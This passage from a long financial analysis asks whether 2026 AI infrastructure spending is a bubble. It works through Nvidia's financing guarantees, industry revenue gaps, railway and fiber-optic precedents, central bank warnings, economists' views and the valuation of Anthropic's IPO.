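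Lost sales would probably hurt Nvidia most, as they did Lucent. If Nvidia reached about $740 billion of revenue in fiscal 2028 and sales then fell by 40%, it would lose some $210 billion of gross profit a year. Paying the entire $105 billion for Ohio at once would cost half that. The minimum-revenue contracts signed by July could cost at most $8 billion in fiscal 2029. The guarantees are unlikely to ruin Nvidia on their own, but they help customers build more than they otherwise could, which would make the eventual drop in orders larger.

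(Some of the totals in circulation make the support look bigger than it is. Tunguz (2026) counted a "stack" of $581 billion in August, and Shilov gives $540 billion for Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers in November. Promises to suppliers make up nearly half of the first figure and almost three-quarters of the second.)

### Nvidia's reply

Kress raised the criticism herself in August. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said, and gave several reasons to disagree.

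The first was that the labs have real and fast-growing demand. She's right, and that's a big difference from many of Lucent's borrowers. But OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, to be deployed through 2030. Renting that much at $13 billion per gigawatt would cost about $156 billion a year, three times OpenAI's annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI already has plenty of users, but it would need to earn far more from them.

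Kress also said that outside lenders judge every neocloud deal on its merits. "We're not making loans," she added. But those deals include Nvidia's promise, so the lenders' approval partly reflects Nvidia's credit. The rate they would charge without the promise would be more informative. The promise covers only part of each site's capacity, though, so lenders still have to believe that the neocloud can rent out some of the rest.

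Her last argument was that if one customer fails, others can use its chips. This is probably true in a shortage. If a single neocloud had gone bankrupt in the autumn of 2026, other companies would have quickly taken over its GPUs, since Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term compute at the time. Nvidia's chips run almost any model, so they are easier to pass on than equipment built for one company. Other companies would probably want the Ohio buildings too, because sites with enough electricity are hard to find.

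It's less convincing for a tenant as large as OpenAI. The Ohio site equals more than half of the capacity Nvidia's neocloud partners expected to have at the end of 2026, and OpenAI's full 12 gigawatts is one and a half times that capacity. Putting that much compute back on the market would push down rents even if nothing else went wrong. And if OpenAI failed, the most likely reason would be that customers were paying too little for tokens, which would hurt the other possible tenants too.

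Suppose the rent on a one-gigawatt site fell by half, from $13 billion a year to $6.5 billion. The owner could easily justify running the chips, since electricity costs only $0.7 billion a year. But if the owner owed $48 billion at 9%, interest would take another $4.3 billion, leaving $1.5 billion a year to pay the staff and repay the debt. The chips would be back in use, as Kress promised, but the lenders would still lose most of their money, because the chips would wear out decades before the owner could repay the debt.

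Redeployment also reduces Nvidia's sales. A lab that takes on 4.25 gigawatts of used equipment doesn't need to buy the same amount new, which would have brought Nvidia up to $170 billion. Making chips easier to move from a failed customer to a healthy one reduces lenders' risk, but it means Nvidia sells fewer new chips after a failure.

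## Does the spending depend on reaching artificial general intelligence?

Huang's answer to Reitzes on the August call implied that the spending doesn't depend on reaching artificial general intelligence. He argued that AI already does useful work at a profit, so nobody has to wait for a milestone before buying more compute. But he also said that demand would "inflect further", and present profits can't by themselves justify a much larger budget next year. The five largest cloud companies are expected to spend over 60% more in 2027 than in 2026, and someone will have to pay for the extra tokens.

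Huang expected agents to use the tokens, with perhaps 10 to 100 agents for each Nvidia employee. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break produces about 1.6 billion a year, which cost roughly $1,600 at $1 per million. Ten agents would cost $16,000 a year, which many firms would pay to give an engineer that help, and a hundred would cost about $160,000. No employee can check what a hundred agents did overnight, so the agents would have to do long jobs reliably without supervision, which is close to what many people mean by AGI.

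Huang also said that AI had already reached AGI for many tasks. If so, the spending doesn't depend on reaching AGI, but only because his standard for it is low. It is more useful to ask how much better AI has to get before the planned data centers pay off.

### The bill for the whole industry

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has been estimating the revenue AI needs since 2023. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) takes Nvidia's annualized data center revenue and doubles it to include buildings and other equipment. He doubles it again because only about half of what end customers pay is left to cover the data center after the other companies in the chain take their margins. The result is easy to misread as a yearly figure, but it is the total customers must pay over the life of one year's equipment.

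The same method works on the hyperscalers' budgets. Nearly $800 billion of spending in 2026 requires about $1.6 trillion from customers, or $320 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. The table shows how the annual figure changes with the equipment's life and the share of customers' money that reaches the data center.

| Assumptions | Needed yearly for 2026 spending | Needed yearly for 2027 spending | Both |
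|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, half reaches the data center | $320bn | $520bn | $840bn |
| 4 years, half | $400bn | $650bn | $1,050bn |
| 5 years, 30% | $533bn | $867bn | $1,400bn |
| 5 years, 70% | $229bn | $371bn | $600bn |

The 30% figure comes from Gartner, a research firm that expects at most that share of AI revenue to go toward the underlying infrastructure, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute, but its suppliers had to pay for electricity and staff out of that, so the share that goes toward infrastructure is probably between 30% and half. The 70% row shows what might happen if competition reduced everyone's margins.

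Actual revenue is far lower. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. Together that is $130 billion, about 40% of what the 2026 equipment alone needs in the first row. There is no good public total for everyone else, including Google, Microsoft's own AI products and smaller labs. If they earned as much again, the industry would still fall short. (The budgets aren't a perfect measure either. They include some spending that has nothing to do with AI, but leave out the neoclouds.)

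So the skeptics are right that current AI revenue can't repay the planned spending. Investors are paying for growth, and revenue would have to grow about 2.5 times each year to reach $840 billion in two years. Growth that fast is conceivable, since Anthropic's annualized revenue was only $9 billion at the end of 2025. But between July and October it rose from $65 billion to $80 billion, a pace of about 2.3 times a year, while OpenAI's barely changed after September. Even $840 billion would pay for only two years' worth of equipment.

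Gartner's own estimate is bleaker. The firm estimates that data center owners need a total of $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030 to earn a 12% return, but expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion. That deadline is strict because equipment installed in 2030 will have had at most a year to earn anything. But Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach that return before the end of 2032 either.

### How Sequoia's question aged

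Cahn's first estimate, in September 2023, was $200 billion. Fernholz writes in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* that it started from about $50 billion in yearly Nvidia GPU sales. The best-known version is the "$600 billion question" of June 2024. The estimate rose to $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's data center sales in the October 2026 quarter would put it at about $1.7 trillion.

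Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year. That figure looked wildly optimistic in 2024, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion, but the two largest labs had passed it by the autumn of 2026.

The amount that AI investments must earn has grown too. Cahn estimates that everything built since ChatGPT's launch must earn roughly $3 trillion over its lifetime, or $600 billion a year over five years. He also writes that AI coding has given data centers a clearer path to income than they had when he began making these estimates, and that Anthropic's growth should leave people "in awe". His firm, Sequoia, helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, so he has no obvious reason to want the figures to look bad.

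### Wider use or better models?

Growth on this scale doesn't necessarily require AGI. If employers spent $350 a month on AI for each of 200 million workers, the total would be $840 billion a year. For a worker who costs $50 an hour, AI covers its monthly price once it saves seven useful hours. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues thought they were already saving almost that much every week. Their estimates may be too high, and 200 million is more people than work in the United States. But most firms still use AI lightly, so use of today's models could grow a lot.

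Today's models will stay useful long after their prices fall. If work that now costs $350 a month costs $35 in two years, employers will save money, but the labs will keep that revenue only if use grows tenfold or they have something better to sell. The labs therefore depend on steady improvement, even if they don't depend on AGI.

The two sources of growth are also hard to separate in practice. Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted delays to data centers and AGI but faster adoption by users. Adoption did speed up, but partly because the models had become more capable. By July, Cahn was attributing that year's renewed surge in spending to agents that can handle long tasks.

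The consulting firm Bain estimates that uses of AI people can already identify could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in revenue a year by 2031, while roughly $6 trillion is needed (McGeever, 2026, *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*). The other $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from new products, robotics, autonomous systems and other applications. In Bain's own article, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, Quinn (2026) writes that AI "must do more than boost productivity" to justify the investment.

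The gap depends heavily on how much of its revenue the industry can spend on infrastructure. Bain thinks yearly spending could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, a quarter of the $6 trillion in revenue needed to justify it, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031 to justify data centres* (2026). If half of revenue could go to infrastructure, as Cahn assumes, $3 trillion would be enough, and the uses Bain can identify would cover 40% to 60% of that. Those uses would also bring in more than the $840 billion a year needed for the equipment bought in 2026 and 2027. Wider use could plausibly pay for that equipment if customers adopt AI quickly enough, but it probably couldn't support $1.5 trillion of new spending every year.

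A Columbia Business School model supports the same conclusion. The 188 gigawatts of American AI capacity built by 2032 would need $3.55 trillion in yearly revenue once mature, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). That is about $19 billion per gigawatt. AI After Hours estimated that Anthropic was already earning $21 billion per gigawatt in April, although its method favors the labs. The difficulty is finding enough customers for 188 gigawatts, nearly 60 times the combined capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025.

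### What investors think they are buying

The labs and their backers promise much more than cheaper office work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. SpaceX, which owns the coding tool Cursor, has forecast a market of $28.5 trillion for its products, including $22.7 trillion for AI applications in business. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a skeptical blog post, quotes a comparison of the $22.7 trillion to 70% of American economic output. Today's chatbots and coding agents would not produce a market that large at any plausible level of adoption. Investors who take the forecast seriously are betting on AI that can do a large share of people's paid work.

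Some prominent researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg.

When AGI arrives matters to whoever owns the chips. Chips bought in 2027 that last five years will be worn out or obsolete by 2032. If AGI arrives in 2029, their owners might make a fortune for three years. If it arrives in 2035, they will have to recover the cost of the chips from ordinary AI work, and the gains from AGI will go to the owners of later chips. The notes for an August episode of Big Technology Podcast with Cahn mention this timing risk and describe the pursuit of AGI as a reason companies keep spending.

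AGI wouldn't guarantee a return even if it came on time. If several labs reached it within months of each other, they would compete on price, and most of the gain would go to their customers. Mark Zandi of Moody's made a similar point about the internet, saying that investors were right about its economic potential "but many still lost lots of money" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*).

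### What would slower progress do to demand?

If AI models stopped improving for a year and sales kept rising, that would be strong evidence that wider use can sustain the growth. A good test would require the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 doesn't meet that standard, because Anthropic was still growing and some customers may have switched.

In late November, two leading labs proposed steps in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws to slow the most advanced AI, though he still opposes stopping it. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest round of training) by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

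It is unlikely to affect demand for compute much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic still has to pay for its compute and has other uses for it. Parekh noted that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so shareholders evidently didn't see the delay as a threat to the business.

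Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Waiting would slow research, but the lab could keep its chips in use with older models.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts the next piece of text. Such a limit would reduce demand for the biggest pretraining runs but not for the chips that serve customers.

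A cap on pretraining alone might not reduce training overall. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that labs would put more compute into *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the best ones. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They score about the same on text prediction, but o1 scores much higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can use enormous amounts of compute, so the cap might barely affect Nvidia.

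*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit that would have a much larger effect. It would apply to the share of a lab's compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than to a model's abilities. The table shows the paper's example of an invented lab.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
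| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The lab in this example uses as many chips as before, but customers get 2.7 times as much capacity. That would be a good test of "compute is revenue". If a shortage of compute is all that limits sales, the lab's revenue should rise about 2.7-fold. If prices had to fall by 63% to fill the new capacity, revenue wouldn't rise.

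The labs might benefit from such a rule. They spend so much on research largely because a rival with a better model can take their customers, and that danger shrinks if every lab has to slow down. A lab that slowed down alone could still lose its customers to rivals.

Moving compute from research to serving customers would probably be bad for Nvidia. If customers' use of compute doubled every year, the capacity freed from research would meet the growth for about 17 months, and the labs could keep increasing their sales over that period without ordering more chips.

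## Is the AI boom a bubble?

In a *bubble*, asset prices or investment are well above what later income can justify. AI revenue would have to grow to several times today's level to justify planned spending on AI, so that spending would fit the definition if the growth never came. But nobody can know later income yet, and many good investments look excessive until customers arrive.

People who argue about the bubble are often answering different questions. Some say there's no bubble because AI is useful. Others say there is one because the companies building data centers won't earn their money back, or because the shares cost too much. These reasons could all be true at once. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center that returns $13 billion over its life. Customers value the service and the builder makes a profit, but investors who bought shares at a price based on a $30 billion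 return will still lose money. Huang's August statement was about usefulness and profit, so even if it were entirely true, an investor could learn little from it about what to pay for a share.

### Railways and fiber

British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s. Parliament passed more than 250 railway acts in 1846 alone, and construction spending reached close to 7% of national income the next year. The railways were about as useful as their promoters had promised. Passenger journeys rose from roughly 30 million in 1845 to roughly 70 million in 1850. But the network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000 over the same period, so each mile of track carried slightly fewer passengers. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between the summer of 1845 and 1850. A promoter who said "track is revenue" in 1845 would have been right that the industry's total revenue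 would grow with the track, but investors who bought shares on that basis would have lost most of their money.

American telecom companies spent around $500 billion, much of it borrowed, on fiber-optic cable and other equipment in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996. WorldCom, one of the largest, helped spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic was growing fast, but the companies had built for far more. Better equipment at the ends of each cable also let each fiber carry more and more data, much as Nvidia's Vera Rubin raises the number of tokens per megawatt.

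In 2002 companies were using less than 5% of the long-distance fiber in the United States, and the price of carrying data had collapsed. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the oceans, had been worth about $47 billion at its peak. After it went bankrupt, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million, less than 1% of the peak. The cables worked, and the cheap capacity later helped make online video possible, but most of the people who had paid for it in the 1990s didn't share in the gains.

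By Kress's account, the cloud companies were using all of their Nvidia chips, so AI in 2026 doesn't look like fiber in 2002. It may look more like fiber in 1999, when customers were still signing contracts for capacity. Unused fiber lasts for decades, but a chip may earn good money for only about five years. If demand for AI arrives late, the buildings and power connections will still be useful, but their owners will need to buy new chips.

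Companies can overbuild even when each one acts sensibly. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models AI as a race in which the winner takes most of the revenue. A textbook contest shows how such a race leads to overbuilding. Suppose five companies compete for a prize of $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the others spend $16 billion each, a company does best by spending $16 billion too. That buys it a one-in-five chance at the prize, worth $20 billion on average, so the bet is sensible. But together the five spend $80 billion, and four of them get nothing.

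### The official warnings

The BIS, a bank for central banks, listed the sustainability of AI investment among the economy's pressure points in *I. Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its June annual report. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes the report on earlier booms in canals, railways and the internet, which "ended with an eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions". The BIS warned that the spending could turn into "a protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint.

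According to Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026), the BIS report also shows that the AI boom is far larger than the railway and internet booms. But that depends on the measure, because the five largest cloud companies' budgets for 2027 equal about 4% of American output, a smaller share than Britain spent on railways in 1847.

The International Monetary Fund also warned on 13 October, in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), that weaker AI investment and profits could set off a fall in AI-related asset prices. It reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in exchange. The funding equals about two-thirds of the promised revenue, so the other $450 billion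 or so has to come from elsewhere, presumably customers. If one of the big recipients got into trouble, its suppliers would lose expected revenue and its backers would lose on their shares and loans at the same time.

The IMF's warning was conditional. 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026) reports the IMF's view that the companies at the center of the boom had so far stayed profitable, and that this had eased the pressure on share valuations.

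The latest of the three came on 26 November in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026), a Dow Jones report, gives the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is around 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies and nearly two-fifths of what the five largest cloud companies plan to spend this year, so most of the money still comes from elsewhere, mainly their own cash.

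Borrowing matters to central banks because defaults can hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. When a share price halves, the loss falls on the owners, but when a borrower defaults, its lenders may also cut their lending to other companies. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that the Bank of England had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far that year, a total that evidently covers more borrowers than the hyperscalers. The headline quotes the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey.

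Bailey warned in November that markets could be overvaluing the returns from AI, that profits could arrive late, and that the public could lose trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He said in the same remarks that AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected. Late profits are an underrated danger, because a neocloud that owes interest every quarter can go bankrupt in 2028 even if its forecast for 2031 turns out to be correct.

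None of these institutions has said that a crash is likely. Their job is to assess how much damage a crash would do, and they would be right to warn about one even if the risk were only one in five.

### Economists and investors

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden, called the boom "probably a bubble" in a conversation with Furman and the economist Paul Krugman, recorded on 12 November and published as *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026). Bernstein compares what the hyperscalers and labs are spending with what they can plausibly earn, much like Cahn's calculation at Sequoia. He and his colleague Ryan Cummings first wrote about that gap in October 2025, when the big companies were paying for most of the spending with their own cash. The borrowing since then has made him more worried. By the same reasoning, he should worry less if earnings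 forecasts rise to meet the spending. He expects AI to raise productivity, perhaps enormously, and sees no conflict between that and a bubble.

Furman told Krugman that he takes different sides on different days. His case for a bubble is that nothing ties customers to one lab. Google won about 90% of the search market, but a customer who finds Claude too expensive can move to ChatGPT, and Claude will even help with the move. He added that most people don't need the newest model, just as most drivers don't need a faster racing car. If he's right about switching, the race described in the BIS paper is even more wasteful than it looks, because the companies are competing for a dominant position that none of them can hold.

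Furman's case against a bubble rests partly on his own misjudgment of Tesla. In April 2017, when Tesla's market value passed those of Ford and General Motors, he decided that it was a bubble. The shares have since risen about 2,000%, so they would have to fall by around 95% to return to the price he thought was absurd. All of his financial assets are in a global stock fund, so, as he pointed out, he is implicitly betting that AI isn't a bubble.

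Krugman said he was "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI is a bubble. The dot-com boom makes him doubtful, because the companies that spent the most on the internet captured little of the gain. But he doesn't see the popular mania of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sports, and this time established companies are doing most of the spending. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) was much surer about the consequences, writing that the end of an AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession and that unemployment would stay high for years. He also noted that hyperscaler shares had dropped 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become far more expensive.

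Dean Baker, an economist who warned early about the American housing bubble, thinks the AI bubble has started to burst. His interview with Graham and Janis (2026), *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!*, discusses rising debt and doubtful returns. The fall in share prices fits his view but doesn't prove much, since good companies' shares also sometimes fall by a quarter.

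The investor Burry objects to how the hyperscalers account for the cost of their chips. The chief investment officer of the German insurer Allianz pointed instead to SpaceX, which went public in June and began raising another $25 billion in bonds almost immediately. He took this as a sign that markets were entering "bubble" territory, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), citing the Financial Times. The reasoning is that companies raise as much as they can when investors are asking the fewest questions. But companies also raise money when they have good uses for it, so heavy fundraising points to a bubble only when considered alongside evidence about returns.

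On the other side, Ives took Nvidia's August results as proof that AI is earning money sooner than expected. Krugman mentions that Azeem Azhar, a technology writer and investor, has several reasons for thinking the spending makes sense. Both sides accept that AI is useful but disagree about how much of the benefit its builders can keep. The evidence on useful work is mixed but improving, and it can't settle that question.

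### How people received Huang's statement

The morning after the August results, Estrada wrote in Fortune that Nvidia had "handed AI bubble skeptics their toughest rebuttal yet". She was impressed mainly by Kress's figures, which showed that nearly 20 AI startups had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, up from 13 at the end of the previous year, and that a growing share of Nvidia's sales went to customers outside the hyperscalers. The startups' revenue is good evidence that people want AI products, but it overlaps with the labs' revenue, because many of the startups pay the labs for their models.

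Investors also liked the results, and Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% that day (Hof, 2026, *It's Nvidia's world. We just live in it*). Huang's slogan probably contributed little to the rise. When he told analysts in February that "compute equals revenues", after another set of excellent results, the shares gained less than 1%. In August Nvidia also forecast 70% growth for the whole of the next fiscal year, which gave investors something much more concrete to price.

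Gizmodo's *‘Compute Equals Revenues’* ran in February under a headline saying that Nvidia "needs" the catchphrase to be true. The headline is fair, since every customer who believes the catchphrase has a reason to buy more chips, but Nvidia's interest in the claim doesn't make it false.

Oreskovic wrote after the February call that Huang's comments might one day be remembered as "the peak of the AI bubble". If not, he argued, the United States was starting one of the greatest economic expansions in its history. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has grown by 70% since the February results, so February was not the peak of spending. The expansion has not happened so far either, as national productivity has improved only modestly.

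Nvidia's November results were better than August's, yet its shares ended that week lower, continuing their long slide. On 4 December they fell 8%, and CoreWeave's fell 12%. Forlini links the drop to the report that OpenAI's revenue was flat and to Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee the previous day. Share prices evidently depend on a lot besides demand for chips.

### Why a low multiple isn't enough

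Investors often judge a share by its *price-to-earnings ratio*, or multiple, which is the price divided by a year's profit per share. Nvidia earned $2.70 per share in the October quarter, or $10.80 a year at that rate. At an illustrative price of $200, a buyer would pay 18.5 times earnings. That is far below the multiple for Cisco, which sold the equipment that directs internet traffic and traded at well over 100 times earnings at its dot-com peak in 2000.

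The multiple is reassuring only if the earnings last. At the same $200 share price, Nvidia would trade at 12 times earnings if its profit rose by half, 37 times if it fell by half, and 93 times if it fell by 80%. American homebuilders looked cheap in 2006, at less than ten times earnings, because record house sales had lifted their profits. Within two years many of them were making huge losses.

A building boom also makes profits look better across the whole industry. When a cloud company buys $100 of chips, Nvidia immediately reports about $75 of gross profit. The cloud company deducts the $100 from its profit over several years, say $20 a year for five years. Together, the two companies show about $55 of extra profit in the first year, before counting any sales of AI services. In each of the next four years they show a $20 cost, which only new sales can cover. While orders keep doubling,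 the early profits outweigh the later costs. If orders stopped, the cloud companies would still have to deduct the cost of chips they had already bought, with no profit from new chip sales to offset it.

A low multiple at Nvidia therefore doesn't refute Bernstein's argument. He doubts that Nvidia's customers will earn enough to keep spending, and Nvidia's earnings come largely from that spending.

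### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic gives investors a more direct way to bet on tokens. On 19 November, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had first marketed (Phillips, *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

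The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, which implies about 18 billion shares. The table multiplies the share price by that count to get the company's total value.

| | Share price | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
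| During trading, 20 November | about $86 | $1.5 trillion |
| Highest price by 4 December | $123.20 | $2.2 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion |

Nolan (2026) gives the price for the second day in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. By Thanksgiving, on 26 November, the shares had slipped below $83, and critics were calling the offering a bust. Terrats (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares had rebounded by more than 40% a week later.

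The rebound added more than $600 billion to Anthropic's value, several times the revenue it expects this year. Its prospects can't have improved that much in a week. Only about 5% of its shares were in the offering, so a fairly small amount of trading sets the price for all of them. More shares will reach the market when employees and early investors are free to sell. Such large swings suggest that investors have very little idea what Anthropic is worth, so its share price is poor evidence for or against a bubble.

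At $120 a share, investors are paying about 27 times Anthropic's annualized revenue of $80 billion. If Anthropic eventually matures into a company worth 20 times its annual profit, it would need to earn about $110 billion a year to justify its $2.2 trillion valuation. At a 25% profit margin, that would take $440 billion of revenue, five and a half times the current rate. This would only keep the share price at $120, giving investors no return for the years of waiting.

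Furman answers this kind of calculation with an argument he calls "small probabilities of infinity". Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic dominates the economy and is worth $20 trillion, and a 90% chance that it ends up worth $200 billion. Its expected value is about $2.2 trillion, so the December price would be fair. Nine times out of ten, shareholders would still lose about 90% of their money, and people would say afterwards that it had obviously been a bubble. The weakness of the argument is that nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance, and at 5% the company would be worth only about $1.2 trillion.

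The record of large initial public offerings is a reason for caution. Terrats notes that 11 of the 15 biggest American ones since 2006 were below their offer price a year later. He is still optimistic about Anthropic, but his company builds its products on Claude. By Phillips' count, five of the six biggest technology offerings from Facebook's onward were below their first-day close after six months. But early losses don't rule out later gains. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value within months of its 2012 offering and later rose to over ten times the offer price.

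### The record of forecasts

Skeptics have been wrong about AI's growth so far. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd counted $100 billion by July, and the total was about $130 billion by autumn.

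Forecasts of AI ability were even further off. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were the exception and slightly overestimated it.

This is strong evidence against the claim that demand for AI is mostly hype. It's also a good reason to distrust confident predictions that revenue can't reach the $840 billion a year needed to pay for the equipment bought in 2026 and 2027. It's much less useful for judging share prices, because those reflect what investors expect, and investors may have expected more than the superforecasters did. Suppose forecasters predict that a lab's revenue will double, investors price its shares for a fivefold rise,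 and revenue quadruples. The shares should fall even though the forecasters were much too cautious.

The company leaders' results are therefore the most relevant to investors, who get many of their expectations from those leaders. Even a small shortfall can lose investors money when the share price already reflects expected success. OpenAI ended November about 20% below its own plan, and its suppliers' shares fell even though its revenue would have amazed most forecasters a year and a half earlier.

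Revenue can also beat every forecast while profit disappoints. Internet traffic doubled every year around 2000, but the network operator Global Crossing still went bankrupt. Todd's review covers what AI can do and how much people pay for it, but not what the labs and cloud companies will have left after paying for the chips.
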